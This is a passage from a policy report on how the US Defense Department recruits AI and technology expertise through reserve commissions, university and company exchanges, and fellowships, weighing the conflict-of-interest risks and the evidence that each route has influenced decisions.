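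Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because knowing which munitions are hard to produce would help an enemy, and the United States had depleted its stocks in the war with Iran. But the Army could release the date of a decision about software developers without revealing much. Based on the public evidence, Detachment 201 has given its members access to senior leaders and units, and it may have influenced at least one personnel practice.

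### The dispute over recusal

The companies' interest in Army business was visible from the start. Just before Bosworth took his oath, Meta announced that it would join the weapons company Anduril in pursuing military contracts, and the partners were competing to build the Army's next headset display. OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. Palantir already had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, according to Military.com. The timing doesn't show that the commissions helped win any of this work, since large contracts usually take months to arrange. But any company that later lost a contract to one of them would have grounds for suspicion.

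Butler promised "firewalls" on the first day and said the officers' work wasn't expected to focus on established acquisition programs or big purchases. Later that month Warren told reporters, "They're not making acquisition decisions." He also said the officers would follow the same conflict-of-interest policies as other reservists, and that Army lawyers would decide what counted as a conflict.

Military.com then reported that the four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department and that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of the potential conflict. The nearly two dozen officials, defense analysts and congressional aides it spoke to strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had handled it. Several officials warned that any future deal with the four companies could look like favoritism and put off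 competitors. One congressional aide was worried because it wasn't obvious what wealthy executives would gain from the arrangement. Military.com suggested that one benefit was constant direct contact with senior Army leaders.

On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate. The group wrote that the executives could use their positions or nonpublic information to benefit their employers, and it compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox", MeriTalk reported. The letter described the roles as "overseeing the use and deployment" of AI, which is broader than the part-time advising the Army described. The group's main legal point doesn't depend on that description, because section 208 also covers advice.

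No outcome of the request has become public. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, published in June 2026, mentioned the request but no result. In the meantime, a new inspector general, Platte Moring, had taken office in December 2025, according to the DoD OIG. An inspector general can look into a complaint without announcing it, so the lack of a public result isn't evidence for or against the officers.

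Palantir's business with the Army kept growing. Ithildin's unsigned online dossiers *Shyam Sankar* and *Detachment 201* record a $10 billion Army-wide agreement with the company in August 2025. The Next Web put Sankar's reported stock and options at more than $200 million, 100 times the holding of the hypothetical engineer in the previous section.

In January 2026 Miller said the Army had put "very tight guardrails" on the officers. He said Sankar, for example, "cannot deal with any program AI, anything in his reserve capacity" but had been very helpful on talent management. In June, Howard told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. Each member files a confidential financial disclosure and takes ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task. He said the law also keeps members out of vendor selection.

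The Army's positions in June 2025 and June 2026 can both be true because they concern different activities. Howard was describing what the officers may do on duty, and section 208 had applied to their on-duty work from the start. Military.com's headline concerned their dealings with the department more generally, including those in their civilian jobs. An executive can stay out of every Army discussion of Palantir while in uniform and still sell Palantir's software to the Pentagon on other days. If the Army treats the executives as special government employees, the law restricts such selling only lightly, because their minimum service is far below the 60 days a year that trigger the wider ban on representing a company.

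Reviewing each task is the most useful safeguard on Howard's list, because it can catch a conflict before the work begins. How well it works depends on the questions the lawyers ask. A strategy for autonomous systems may be too broad for section 208 to cover, even though it could raise demand for the products of a member's company. The Army hasn't published any recusals or said how many tasks its lawyers turned down, and the disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders can't check the system.

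Munitions data would be a good case for checking whether the guardrails held. On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027. His memo credited the company with improving the department's understanding of delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. Two months earlier, Detachment 201 had claimed influence on much the same subject. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) cites sources who traced the memo to Business Operators for National Defense, a separate program that places executives in the procurement system. Nothing public connects the detachment to the memo. If the Army named the detachment members who worked on munitions data, that would help show whether the guardrails kept Sankar out of that work.

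Strict recusal protects the Army but works against the unit's purpose. The Army recruited Sankar for his knowledge of data and AI, but it can't use him on AI programs because his company sells to them. He may well know a lot about hiring engineers, but the Army could get that advice from many people who don't own Palantir stock. McGrew looked easier to use in 2025, because he had already left his post at OpenAI and the U.S. Army Reserve's *ARMY RESERVE IMAGES* lists robotics and large language models among his specialties. The Army would probably get more advice on AI from recently departed researchers who have sold their shares than from serving executives of its largest suppliers.

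### Why does an adviser need a uniform?

Executives don't need a commission to brainstorm with generals, and the Pentagon has long consulted them through boards and contracts. When DefenseScoop asked Miller why these advisers couldn't remain civilians, he first said that they wanted to serve in uniform and that the law allows a higher starting rank for people with their education and experience. He added that units respond differently to someone "wearing the cloth of our nation", and that the officers can deploy and face the same dangers as the soldiers they advise.

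The argument is plausible for work inside a unit, because soldiers may mention broken software to an officer who spends a week in the field with them but not to a visiting salesman. It is weaker for remote work, and it would be stronger overall if the Army had shown how much time members spend with units. According to one of the Ithildin dossiers, members don't deploy to combat zones, which conflicts with Miller's account.

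Butler said, "We've done this over and over when our nation needed top talent," but that the Army used to wait for a war. Military.com considered the practice largely unprecedented in the modern era. The best argument for commissioning people in peacetime is that they will already have rank, training and contacts if a war begins. Katherine Kuzminski, a military personnel expert at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Military.com that a conflict in the Indo-Pacific would require more people like these, including logistics experts from companies such as UPS and FedEx. The first four executives joined as individual mobilization augmentees, a category of reservist meant to help the Army expand quickly in an emergency. On this view, the Army should judge Detachment 201 partly by how ready its members are, and seven executives with little training are a small start.

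### Reserve units for working technologists

Other reserve units rely more on people who already have military experience. The Navy Innovation Unit, which the Navy was still rolling out in November 2026, combines 15 serving reservists who work at Silicon Valley companies with 10 newcomers from the private sector. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy's assistant secretary for manpower and reserve affairs, said the newcomers would be founders and chief executives (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*). They will enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, the latter equal in rank to an Army lieutenant colonel.

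Pairing founders with experienced reservists addresses a weakness of Detachment 201. A founder may quickly see that the Navy has designed a piece of software badly but not know which office can change it. A reservist with ten years' service is more likely to know, and may also recognize that a step that seems pointless exists because ships lose their network connection at sea.

*Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Navy advertised openly in June for experts in AI, robotics, cybersecurity and other fields who had start-up experience or a record of delivering large products. About 300 people applied for the 10 new places. Successful applicants keep their private jobs. An open search gives the Navy a better chance of finding people without ties to its suppliers than the Army had when Sankar helped choose his colleagues. The number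 of applications shows that willingness to serve isn't the main constraint, at least for 10 prestigious posts. The Navy hasn't reported any results, and Kohlmann's invitation to the newcomers to "go run wild within our systems" doesn't specify who will decide whether to adopt their ideas.

The Marine Corps created its Marine Innovation Unit in 2022 to find reservists with technical careers and assign them to technology projects. The Army's 75th Innovation Command, based in Houston, uses part-time soldiers' civilian skills to scout commercial technology. Many of the reservists in these units are engineers and managers rather than famous executives. They have usually completed ordinary military training. A mid-level engineer is also less likely than a chief technology officer to negotiate their company's contracts.

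Neither unit appears to have published a measure of its output, such as the number of prototypes that soldiers or marines now use. Public records mostly describe the units' activities. A U.S. Army Reserve photo caption, for instance, describes a major from the 75th visiting a contractor's test site in Arizona in September 2024 to learn about a prototype control panel for several drones. The major may have written a report that led the Army to buy the panel or avoid a bad purchase, but the caption describes only the visit. Both units have had more time to produce results than the newer Detachment 201, so their lack of figures is harder to excuse. A count of their recommendations, with the name of the office that accepted or rejected each, would be enough to start judging the units.

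### Israel's technology reservists

Israeli reservists have had much clearer effects. Many Israeli engineers do their compulsory service in technical intelligence units before they join companies, and the military can call them back. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it called up huge numbers of reservists. *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, by Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer (New York Times, April 2025), reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, set up a center called the Studio to match experts with AI projects. The unit's enlisted soldiers worked there with reservists from companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

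The wartime tools included facial recognition for identifying Palestinians, an Arabic-language chatbot for searching and analyzing intelligence, and software for estimating a caller's location from the sound of a call. In late October 2023, Israeli officers used the audio tool to look for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and it gave them an approximate location. An airstrike on the area on October 31 killed him. It also killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths in conflicts.

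Detachment 201 lacks evidence like this, which connects a tool to a dated decision. The reservists' role is less certain. The article attributed many of Israel's wartime AI projects to the partnership between soldiers and reservists, but engineers in Unit 8200 had developed an earlier version of the audio tool about a decade before, and reservists may not have worked on the new one. The officers themselves decided how many civilian deaths they were prepared to accept, though an approximate location may have led them to strike a wider area.

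The evidence linking reservists to the chatbot is stronger. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had trained a large language model on a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications, and had brought in reservists with expertise in such models after the war began. The unit couldn't send secret intercepts to a commercial service, so it needed people who could build a model inside a closed military network. Few career soldiers had that skill in 2023.

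Intelligence officers told the New York Times that the facial recognition system sometimes flagged the wrong people, whom soldiers then arrested and interrogated. The chatbot had trouble with slang and sometimes returned pictures of pipes when users asked for guns, so specialists in Arabic dialects had to correct its work. Human rights researchers told the Guardian that training a model on the private conversations of people under occupation invaded their privacy, and that the model's errors could incriminate innocent people. Hadas Lorber, a former official of Israel's National Security Council, said the technologies had produced important results on the battlefield but raised serious ethical questions and needed checks, with humans making the final decisions. The Israeli military said it was committed to the lawful and responsible use of such tools.

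The Israeli reservists had advantages that an American executive serving 14 days a year doesn't have. Many already knew the unit and its data, and during the war they could work full time. They wrote software, while the members of Detachment 201 mainly advise. American reserve units could copy part of this without conscription by choosing working engineers who have served before and giving them several weeks on a single project. The units would also need someone outside the project to test the tools, and the authority to stop using them, because engineers building quickly under wartime pressure can put an unreliable system into service.

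## Do temporary exchanges with companies and universities work?

An exchange can bring an outside expert into an agency full-time for a year or more, compared with the 14 days a year that the Army asks of its technology executives. People on loan from universities and research centers have run Defense Department research programs, including at least one in AI. Exchanges with companies seem to have mainly trained the department's own staff.

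### How a university lends a researcher

An expert qualifies for a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (an IPA assignment) after at least 90 days in a career position at a university or other eligible institution. The assignment can be full-time, part-time or occasional and can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more, according to GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022).

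The agencies in GAO's review always used a "detail", in which the researcher stays on the university's payroll, professors keep their tenure, and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. An agency can instead appoint the researcher to a federal post, but then it has to pay the federal rate for the job and can't reimburse the university for the salary. Federal employees can also go to a university under the act, but afterwards they must work for the government for as long as they were away.

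AI companies can't take part because the act doesn't cover for-profit organizations. An engineer who left an AI company for a career post at a university could qualify after 90 days, though any company shares they kept might still create a conflict of interest. *Trading Places* (2021), a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, recommended that Congress open the act to for-profit organizations. Congress would then have to decide whether agencies could still reimburse salaries when the employer is a company. If they could, a company might in effect sell an employee's time to the government without competing for a contract.

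### What did agencies use IPA assignments for?

GAO chose four agencies that it thought might use the program often: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Even at these agencies, people on loan made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce in any year.

| Agency | Outside experts who started, fiscal 2016–2020 | Federal staff who left on assignment |
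|---|---|---|
| Army | 174 | 1 |
| Navy | 84 | 0 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 33 | 0 |
| Air Force | 12 | 0 |
| General Services Administration | 92 | 29 |
| Energy Department | 70 | 1 |
| NASA | 54 | 10 |

DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, borrowed far fewer people than the Army but gave them more authority. In nearly all of the 11 DARPA agreements that GAO reviewed, the expert was put in charge of a research program or effort. One expert, from a federally funded research center, developed and managed AI programs. DARPA officials told GAO that this work had led to major innovations in voice recognition for national security and other uses.

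A DARPA program manager helps decide which research gets funded, so this account is better evidence of influence than anything public about the Army's technology executives. It still isn't proof, because it comes from the agency that hired the expert, and another manager might have backed the same work.

The Army's assignments were more varied. In the 11 agreements GAO read, professors taught physics and military history to cadets, studied camouflage, and wrote analysis for the Army War College. One researcher worked on adapting robotic perception to military medicine. So not all of the Army's 174 assignments can be counted as technical advising, let alone advice on AI, though GAO's sample was too small to show what share were technical.

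Across 53 agreements at the four agencies, the agency most often reimbursed all or most of the expert's salary, benefits and travel. The Energy Department asks the home institution to cover at least 15% of salary and benefits. Seven of the nine institutions in GAO's sample did, which saved the department about $33,000 per assignment. NASA started asking for 10% in 2008 but stopped two years later because most of the universities it worked with couldn't afford to share the cost.

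DARPA capped salary reimbursement at $181,500 in 2020, and its officials called that cap one of the biggest barriers to using the program. They exceeded the cap in two of the 11 cases to match what the experts already earned.

### Why agencies rarely used the program

Officials at all four agencies told GAO that many of their colleagues didn't know the program existed. They were also reluctant to send out their own staff because the jobs would stay empty for years. Energy officials said some candidates had turned down offers because of limits on what they could do after leaving government. These explanations came from officials, and GAO didn't survey the researchers who had declined offers.

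Agencies often found candidates through existing partnerships or personal contacts instead of advertising. This was quicker than ordinary hiring, but it favored people officials already knew. An agency with few contacts in AI would have trouble finding the right researcher this way.

Nobody has a reliable count of IPA assignments across the government. The Energy Department told GAO that 53 outside experts had started between fiscal 2016 and June 2019, while the central database at OPM, the government's personnel agency, showed one. The rest were missing because agencies have to report appointments to OPM but not details, in which experts remain employees of their home institutions. The Defense Department couldn't determine whether some of its components had used the program.

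GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM objected that the extra reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program. GAO had recorded no change as of May 2024, and OPM repeated in its *Appendix* on audit recommendations, part of its fiscal 2026 budget reporting, that it didn't plan to act. GAO got usable numbers from most agencies just by asking, so the burden can't be very large.

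OPM did carry out GAO's other recommendation in July 2022, when it clarified what a borrowed expert may do as a supervisor. The expert can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but can't rate, discipline or reward federal employees. A university researcher could direct an AI testing project day to day while a permanent official handled the staff's performance reviews.

### How a company lends an engineer

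Agencies need permission from Congress to borrow company staff, partly because federal law generally forbids them to accept free work. The Defense Department got that permission in 2016 with the Public-Private Talent Exchange (PPTE), which also sends department employees to companies. Each exchange requires a written agreement among the department, the company and the employee, according to the department's *Information Paper* of May 2025. Assignments last three months to two years, and the parties can renew them for up to four years in total.

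Under the Defense Department's Public-Private Talent Exchange (PPTE), a company that sends an employee to the department can't charge that employee's pay to the government through a federal contract. The visitor may not do "inherently governmental" work, which only officials should do, such as awarding a contract. A company engineer in the PPTE therefore has less authority than a university researcher running a program at DARPA. At least 20% of the visitors that each part of the department accepts in a year must come from small businesses.

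To go to a company, department employees must hold a permanent job at grade 12 or above on the General Schedule, and they stay on the government payroll while they are there. When they return, they must work for the government for twice as long as they were away. Anyone who breaks the agreement without good reason may have to repay the cost of the assignment.

A related program, the Cyber and Information Technology Exchange Program, covers technical staff at grade 11 or above. Assignments normally last three to 12 months, and returning government employees must stay in government only for as long as they were away. According to the Department of War's *Cyber Workforce Rotation Programs* page, company visitors must file a financial disclosure, take ethics training and sign a statement that disqualifies them from matters related to their employer. For example, an engineer from OpenAI could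 help an Air Force office test another supplier's image recognition software, but would have to leave any discussion of buying ChatGPT.

According to the Partnership for Public Service's 2021 summary of the PPTE rules, company participants needed a secret-level clearance and a salary of no more than $172,500. Those conditions suited mid-career staff at defense contractors but would have ruled out many engineers at the leading AI laboratories, who often earn more and have never needed a clearance.

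### How many people take part, and how many work on AI?

The Defense Department's components have to report on their exchanges every year, but the department doesn't appear to have published yearly totals for how many people it sends out and how many it takes in. The scattered public evidence suggests that the program is small and sends out more people than it takes in.

Twenty organizations took part in the pilot year, according to Booz Allen's *Taking Public-Private Partnership to the Next Level*. The companies it names were established contractors and consultancies such as Boeing, Raytheon and Deloitte. In 2020, more department employees applied than companies had places for, according to NIB's *Expertise on Loan*. The U.S. Army's *A Digital Dive* describes a group of government staff who were placed at companies for six months, starting in fiscal 2024, to learn digital engineering. More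 recently, two employees of an Army test center in Arizona took company placements (Henderson, 2026, *Up-and-Coming Yuma Test Center Employees Share PPTE Program Experiences*).

This pattern fits the program's purpose. The office that runs its main stream calls it "acquisition-focused professional development" in HCI's *Public-Private Talent Experience*. A contracting officer who spends six months at a technology company may well become a better buyer, but the government gets the knowledge of AI secondhand.

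Some technical staff also move from companies into government. Jamal Mahboob, an engineer at Google's public sector business, began working for the Air Force at the Pentagon in September 2023, according to *From Google to the Pentagon* (Mahboob, 2024), his account on his employer's website. His case shows that a major AI company can use the exchange. It also shows that the exchange has a built-in conflict of interest, because Google sells to the Pentagon and paid his salary while he worked there.

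No total exists for AI assignments either, but the openings for 2026 give some idea. The Department of War advertised more than 45 across the cyber exchange and a separate rotation program among federal agencies, according to *Beyond Technology* (Nelson, 2026). The first 29 openings in its *Cyber Workforce Rotational Programs* listing include ten for company staff, and two of those have AI in the title. One was for an "AI Digital Transformation Specialist" at the Air Force's test and evaluation center in New Mexico, and the other for an "AI Solutions Architect" at the agency that runs schools for military families. The Space Force wanted an AI program manager but listed that job in the rotation program, which is open only to current government employees.

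Each military service must offer at least five openings and send at least five employees, and so must the defense agencies as a group. Those openings may go unfilled, and the services and agencies can meet the quota entirely through the rotation program, without ever hosting anyone from a company.

### What participants say

The Partnership for Public Service's 2021 study, produced with the consulting firm EY, was based on interviews, a roundtable, and a review of the laws and earlier research. People who ran or joined exchanges said they had picked up new skills, built useful relationships and, in some cases, won promotion. A civilian Navy employee, for example, was working at a consulting firm when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The firm moved online overnight and taught her to lead a team remotely, which she then did back at the Navy.

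The study's best example of a changed decision comes from outside defense. Customs and Border Protection borrowed a Walt Disney Company executive who knew how theme parks handle crowds, and then gave airport passengers clearer signs, videos and clocks showing how long they would wait. The study links those changes to the executive's advice, but it doesn't report whether the lines moved faster or whether the agency had already planned the signs.

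Managers said recruiting companies was one of their hardest tasks. Some companies feared that an exchange could make them lose government contracts, and some doubted that they would learn much from a federal agency. An AI company that is short of engineers has even more reason to hesitate. Short exchanges also have limits. Meghan Chu, a civilian Navy employee, said her host company expected people to network and find their own work, which she found hard to do in six months.

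This is weak evidence about whether exchanges work. The 24 people thanked in the study for their input were all current or former federal officials, many of whom ran exchange programs, and none spoke for a company that had lent or borrowed staff. Several managers said employees might leave for their host companies, but none could recall a case. They also said their programs had avoided conflicts of interest. Managers would probably have heard about a quick resignation, but they might not have noticed a visitor steering a project toward their employer's product.

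OGE, the government's ethics office, was more worried and had warned Congress in 2019 that company staff on loan could have "divided loyalties" because their employers kept paying them. It found this especially troublesome in purchasing, and thought the main remedy was to stop companies from paying their staff during an exchange. Congress didn't do that, and it relaxed the rules on what visitors may do after an exchange in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

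### Section 821 and the engineer who goes back

Section 821 of the act exempts company participants in the PPTE from section 207 of Title 18, which restricts former officials' contacts with the government. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* gives the example of a top engineer who leaves a contractor for a one-year assignment. Before the change, the department says, the engineer couldn't communicate with the former office for one to two years after returning to the company, which stalled projects, harmed the engineer's career and led many experts to decline assignments. Now the engineer can discuss projects with former colleagues immediately after returning.

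The department describes the old rule incorrectly in its example. A mid-career engineer could still have talked to their former office, because the one-year ban on lobbying a whole department applied only to senior officials. The engineer's main restriction was narrower than the department suggests, but it was permanent. It banned lobbying about specific contracts or cases the engineer had worked on.

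The other ethics statutes still apply during the assignment. They include the bribery law, the limits on representing others before the government, the penalties for disclosing confidential information, section 208 on financial conflicts of interest, and the rules on obtaining and disclosing information about bids. Section 209, which bans outside pay for government work, also applies, even though the company pays the visitor in this program. OGE had asked Congress to exempt those salaries explicitly.

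There is a reasonable case for the change. The Energy officials' experience with IPA candidates shows that section 207 deters some people, and a company may not want to lend an engineer who can't work freely with a major customer afterwards. Section 208 also prevents many of the same conflicts beforehand, because visitors who stay out of everything that affects their employer should rarely have worked on a contract that the employer later wants to discuss.

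But an employer's interests can change. An engineer might spend a year overseeing another company's testing contract in a field that the engineer's employer doesn't work in. If the employer entered that field a year later, the engineer could now lobby former colleagues to replace the other company. Section 207 would have prevented this. The risk is greater in an exchange than in ordinary government service because the visitor is expected to return to the company. The fact sheet lists the "insights and relationships" that an engineer brings back among the benefits to the company, but a competitor that hadn't lent anyone might consider them an unfair advantage.

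Scott Amey, general counsel of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made a similar objection to looser limits on behind-the-scenes work by former Pentagon officials. He told Responsible Statecraft that this would favor companies with good connections over those that do better work. He was discussing a different rule, but his argument applies at least as well to exchange participants who stay on their company's payroll.

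Congress could have lifted the other restrictions and kept only the ban on lobbying about matters a visitor had personally worked on. The engineer could then have resumed normal technical contact with the department, but could not have lobbied it about those contracts. The department doesn't appear to have published figures on how many experts declined because of section 207, or how many have applied since Congress lifted it, so it is hard to tell what the government gained in return for the added risk.

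The change may also leave out many of the technical visitors it was meant to attract, because it covers only people who serve under the PPTE's own statute. The cyber exchange has separate legal authority until that authority expires and the two programs merge, so company engineers who come through it may still be subject to section 207.

Congress's next chance to revisit the exemption is the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. In July 2026, Field (2026) compared the two chambers' versions in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and found lawmakers worried that the Pentagon wasn't using the flexible powers it already had. If Congress required the department to publish yearly PPTE numbers, it could check whether that was true of exchanges.

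### Exchanges with intelligence agencies

A 2019 law gives the intelligence agencies their own exchange, with assignments of three months to two years and one more year possible. Companies and nonprofits can both take part. An agency may reimburse a small business for the pay of an employee the business lends, which the Defense Department's program doesn't offer. This could matter for AI, since a start-up with 20 engineers can't easily lend one for a year at its own expense. Section 821 doesn't cover this exchange, so company staff who join an intelligence agency are still subject to section 207 when they leave.

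The intelligence agencies took years to start their exchange program with companies. A working group from the 18 agencies wrote guidelines and planned a pilot, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, drew up a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. The office presented the program to companies in 2022 (Hrabosky, *ODNI Introduces New Talent Exchange Program With Private Sector*). The first participants were intelligence officers who went to companies in the space sector, according to Federal News Network's *Intel agencies look to build skills through public-private talent exchange*.

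Sending officers to companies first made sense because the officers already had clearances and the agencies didn't have to show company staff any secrets. But it meant the first group brought no outside AI experts into intelligence work. The agencies don't appear to have published how many company staff they have hosted since, and some of those postings could be secret.

### Britain's part-time alternative

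Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has borrowed company staff since 2017 through a scheme called Industry 100, named for an early aim of bringing in up to 100 people. The staff split their time between the center and their employers, who continue to pay them.

Part-time exchanges suit a field that changes as quickly as AI. An engineer who spends most of the week at an AI company can tell officials about a weakness the company found a few days earlier, while one on a two-year posting gradually loses touch with the newest systems. The company also gives up less of the engineer's time, which should make it more willing to lend good people. But a part-time visitor may never become fully involved in the work. James McLain, a hospital executive at the Department of Veterans Affairs who spent a year at a healthcare company, told the Partnership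 for Public Service that being there full-time was valuable because some projects became very intense.

Part-time work also makes conflicts of interest harder to manage. A restriction that begins when the assignment ends does little if the engineer returns to the company every week, so the agency has to control what the engineer sees from the first day. That is easier when the engineer is helping defend against hackers, where companies and the government mostly want the same thing, than when the agency is choosing between suppliers. The PPTE law doesn't prohibit part-time exchanges, so the Defense Department could try the British approach for AI security without asking Congress for new powers.

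## What do technical fellowships and two-year appointments add?

The government can hire an expert as an employee for a year or two, which avoids the limits on what a visitor on exchange from a company may do. A nonprofit can also choose a technologist and pay for them to work as a fellow in an agency or a congressional office. Both arrangements put an expert in the office every day, but the nonprofits' fellows mostly work on policy, while the government's recent recruits mostly build software.

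### Fellows chosen by a nonprofit

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know AI or biotechnology in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. It placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and was preparing another 35 for 2026, its largest group so far, according to a Horizon job advertisement. The 2027 fellows will train remotely and part-time from January to March in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). Horizon then helps them find a host.

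The Horizon Fellowship funds one or two years of full-time work. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists pay of $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 toward health care. Some fellows spend their first year at a think tank, where they are no closer to government decisions than other outside analysts, and their second in Congress or at an agency.

Two older programs are similar. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run fellowships since 1973 for scientists with doctorates and for experienced engineers. AAAS fellows spend a year in Congress or an agency, including the Defense Department, and agencies can renew their fellowships for a second year. AAAS classes have usually been far larger than Horizon's, but they cover every science, so only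 some fellows know much about AI. Host agencies normally fund their own AAAS fellows, while scientific societies and other donors fund those in Congress.

### Tech Force and War Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms. The administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). In June 2026 OPM and the Pentagon added War Force, a recruiting drive for defense posts.

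War Force recruits "forward-deployed engineers", who build software alongside the people who use it. The job notice on USAJobs requires no degree. Applicants take a general skills test and a 90-minute coding test, and those who pass go on to a resume review and an interview. The Pentagon can extend the two-year term to four years, but recruits have no right to a job afterwards. They must be able to get a secret or top secret clearance, and some will work inside individual military units, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*.

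| Program | Who selects | Pay | Term | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Horizon, then the host office | $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows | One or two years | More than 80 placed by early 2026, with 35 more due that year |
| Tech Force | OPM screens, then agencies choose | About $150,000 to $200,000 | Two years, extendable to four | About 500 at work in November 2026, against a goal of 1,000 |
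| War Force | OPM screens, then the Pentagon chooses | From $125,776, depending on location | Two years, extendable to four | Hundreds sought; included in Tech Force |

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many War Force recruits have started. Even if it hires all the engineers it wants, it will have fewer technical staff than before. Its civilian workforce shrank by nearly 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, and it reportedly lost some 7,600 IT employees, according to *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026). The recruits may know newer tools than the people who left but won't know the department's systems.

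Many won't know much about frontier AI either. The first Tech Force fellow to join OPM had graduated from college the year before. Tech Force hires enter at grade 14, near the top of the General Schedule, and a person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience and skills typical of that grade. OPM responded by trying to recruit more than 100 experienced managers from technology companies to lead the teams, but in May 2026 only three or four were in the process of joining.

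### Why did hiring fall behind?

By May, OPM had made 180 to 200 Tech Force hires, but only 10 people had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, had predicted in its analysis *US Tech Force* that security clearances would be one of several causes of delay. Tech Force hires under Schedule A, which lets agencies skip much of the ordinary hiring process, which takes about 100 days. Schedule A doesn't speed up clearances, which typically take two to six months and sometimes longer. LawAI recommended interim clearances, which let people start work before the investigation ends, and suspected that agencies underuse them because they overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied. Interim clearances would help less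 in intelligence agencies, where many posts involve material that people with interim clearances usually can't see.

LawAI also worried about how the program is funded. OPM recruits the fellows, but each agency has to pay for its own, and the program began without a dedicated appropriation from Congress. An agency that had set its budget before Tech Force existed would have to pay the salaries with money budgeted for other purposes.

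Agencies pick from shared lists and may compete for the same candidates. Over the last ten years of the Presidential Management Fellows program, in which OPM also chose finalists for agencies to hire, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies paid OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring gave candidates time to find other work. LawAI suggested matching candidates with agencies based on both sides' rankings, as is done with medical graduates and hospitals.

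OPM's figures from June largely support this analysis. In a memo to agency heads, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) listed 911 Tech Force candidates who had passed screening and were available to hire. He asked agencies to remove obstacles such as unconfirmed funding and delays in starting security checks. With about 60 people at work and 911 waiting, there was clearly no shortage of willing engineers, though the memo doesn't show how much of the delay each obstacle caused.

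LawAI may have been too optimistic about Schedule A. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval program for cloud software, wrote in an August post that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. The War Force notice places qualified veterans ahead of all other candidates. FedScoop reported that Waterman's agency temporarily put him on leave after the post. That may discourage other officials from explaining what is going wrong.

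### What can a fellow do that an adviser can't?

A technical fellow can write policy that an adviser could only comment on. Suppose a Senate committee wants the Pentagon to test AI systems before it fields them. Someone has to decide whether the test covers the model alone or the whole weapon, whether the vendor may run it, and whether the Pentagon must repeat it when the vendor updates the model a month later. Staff often make these choices in a draft that few people see. A fellow in the office can explain the same afternoon why a test of the old model is weak evidence about the updated one, while a board that meets four times a year may not read the text until it has become law.

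In an agency, an expert with the right appointment can also read the contract and question the vendor. If a company reports that its system is 95% accurate, the expert can ask what data that figure is based on and follow up the next day if the answer is vague. Tech Force recruits can do this as federal employees, while a nonprofit's fellow may have less authority, depending on the kind of appointment. Fellows in Congress can draft text but cannot vote, and a member or senior aide can delete what they write.

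Tracing an AI provision in defense law to a particular fellow is very hard. The annual defense authorization act combines hundreds of provisions from members, committees and the Pentagon. Bills name their sponsors but not the aides who drafted them, and early drafts usually stay private. To prove influence, a researcher would need a draft from before the fellow's change, the change itself, and some reason to think the office would otherwise have kept the old wording. Lists of placements show only that fellows had access, which is a problem both for people who praise fellowships and for critics who infer from the same lists that fellows are steering policy.

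The evidence for fixed-term technologists is better, although the clearest case isn't about AI. The Defense Digital Service, created in 2015, brought engineers from private companies into the Pentagon for tours of about two years. In 2016 it ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first program to pay outside hackers for finding security flaws. In less than a month, the hackers found 138 valid flaws in the department's public websites, and the program cost about $150,000. Technology companies had paid for such reports for years, and the engineers knew how to organize the work. The evidence linking the engineers to the program is strong because the same team designed and ran it. But they still needed the support of the defense secretary, Ash Carter, and the Pentagon might eventually have copied the practice without them.

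The Pentagon's AI office seems to want more recruits of that kind. On its *Build with us* page, the Department of War asks for people who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks". It is easier to trace software to the recruit who built it than to trace a sentence in a bill to a policy fellow, so War Force could eventually produce better evidence of influence than the policy fellowships have.

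### The dispute over Horizon's funders

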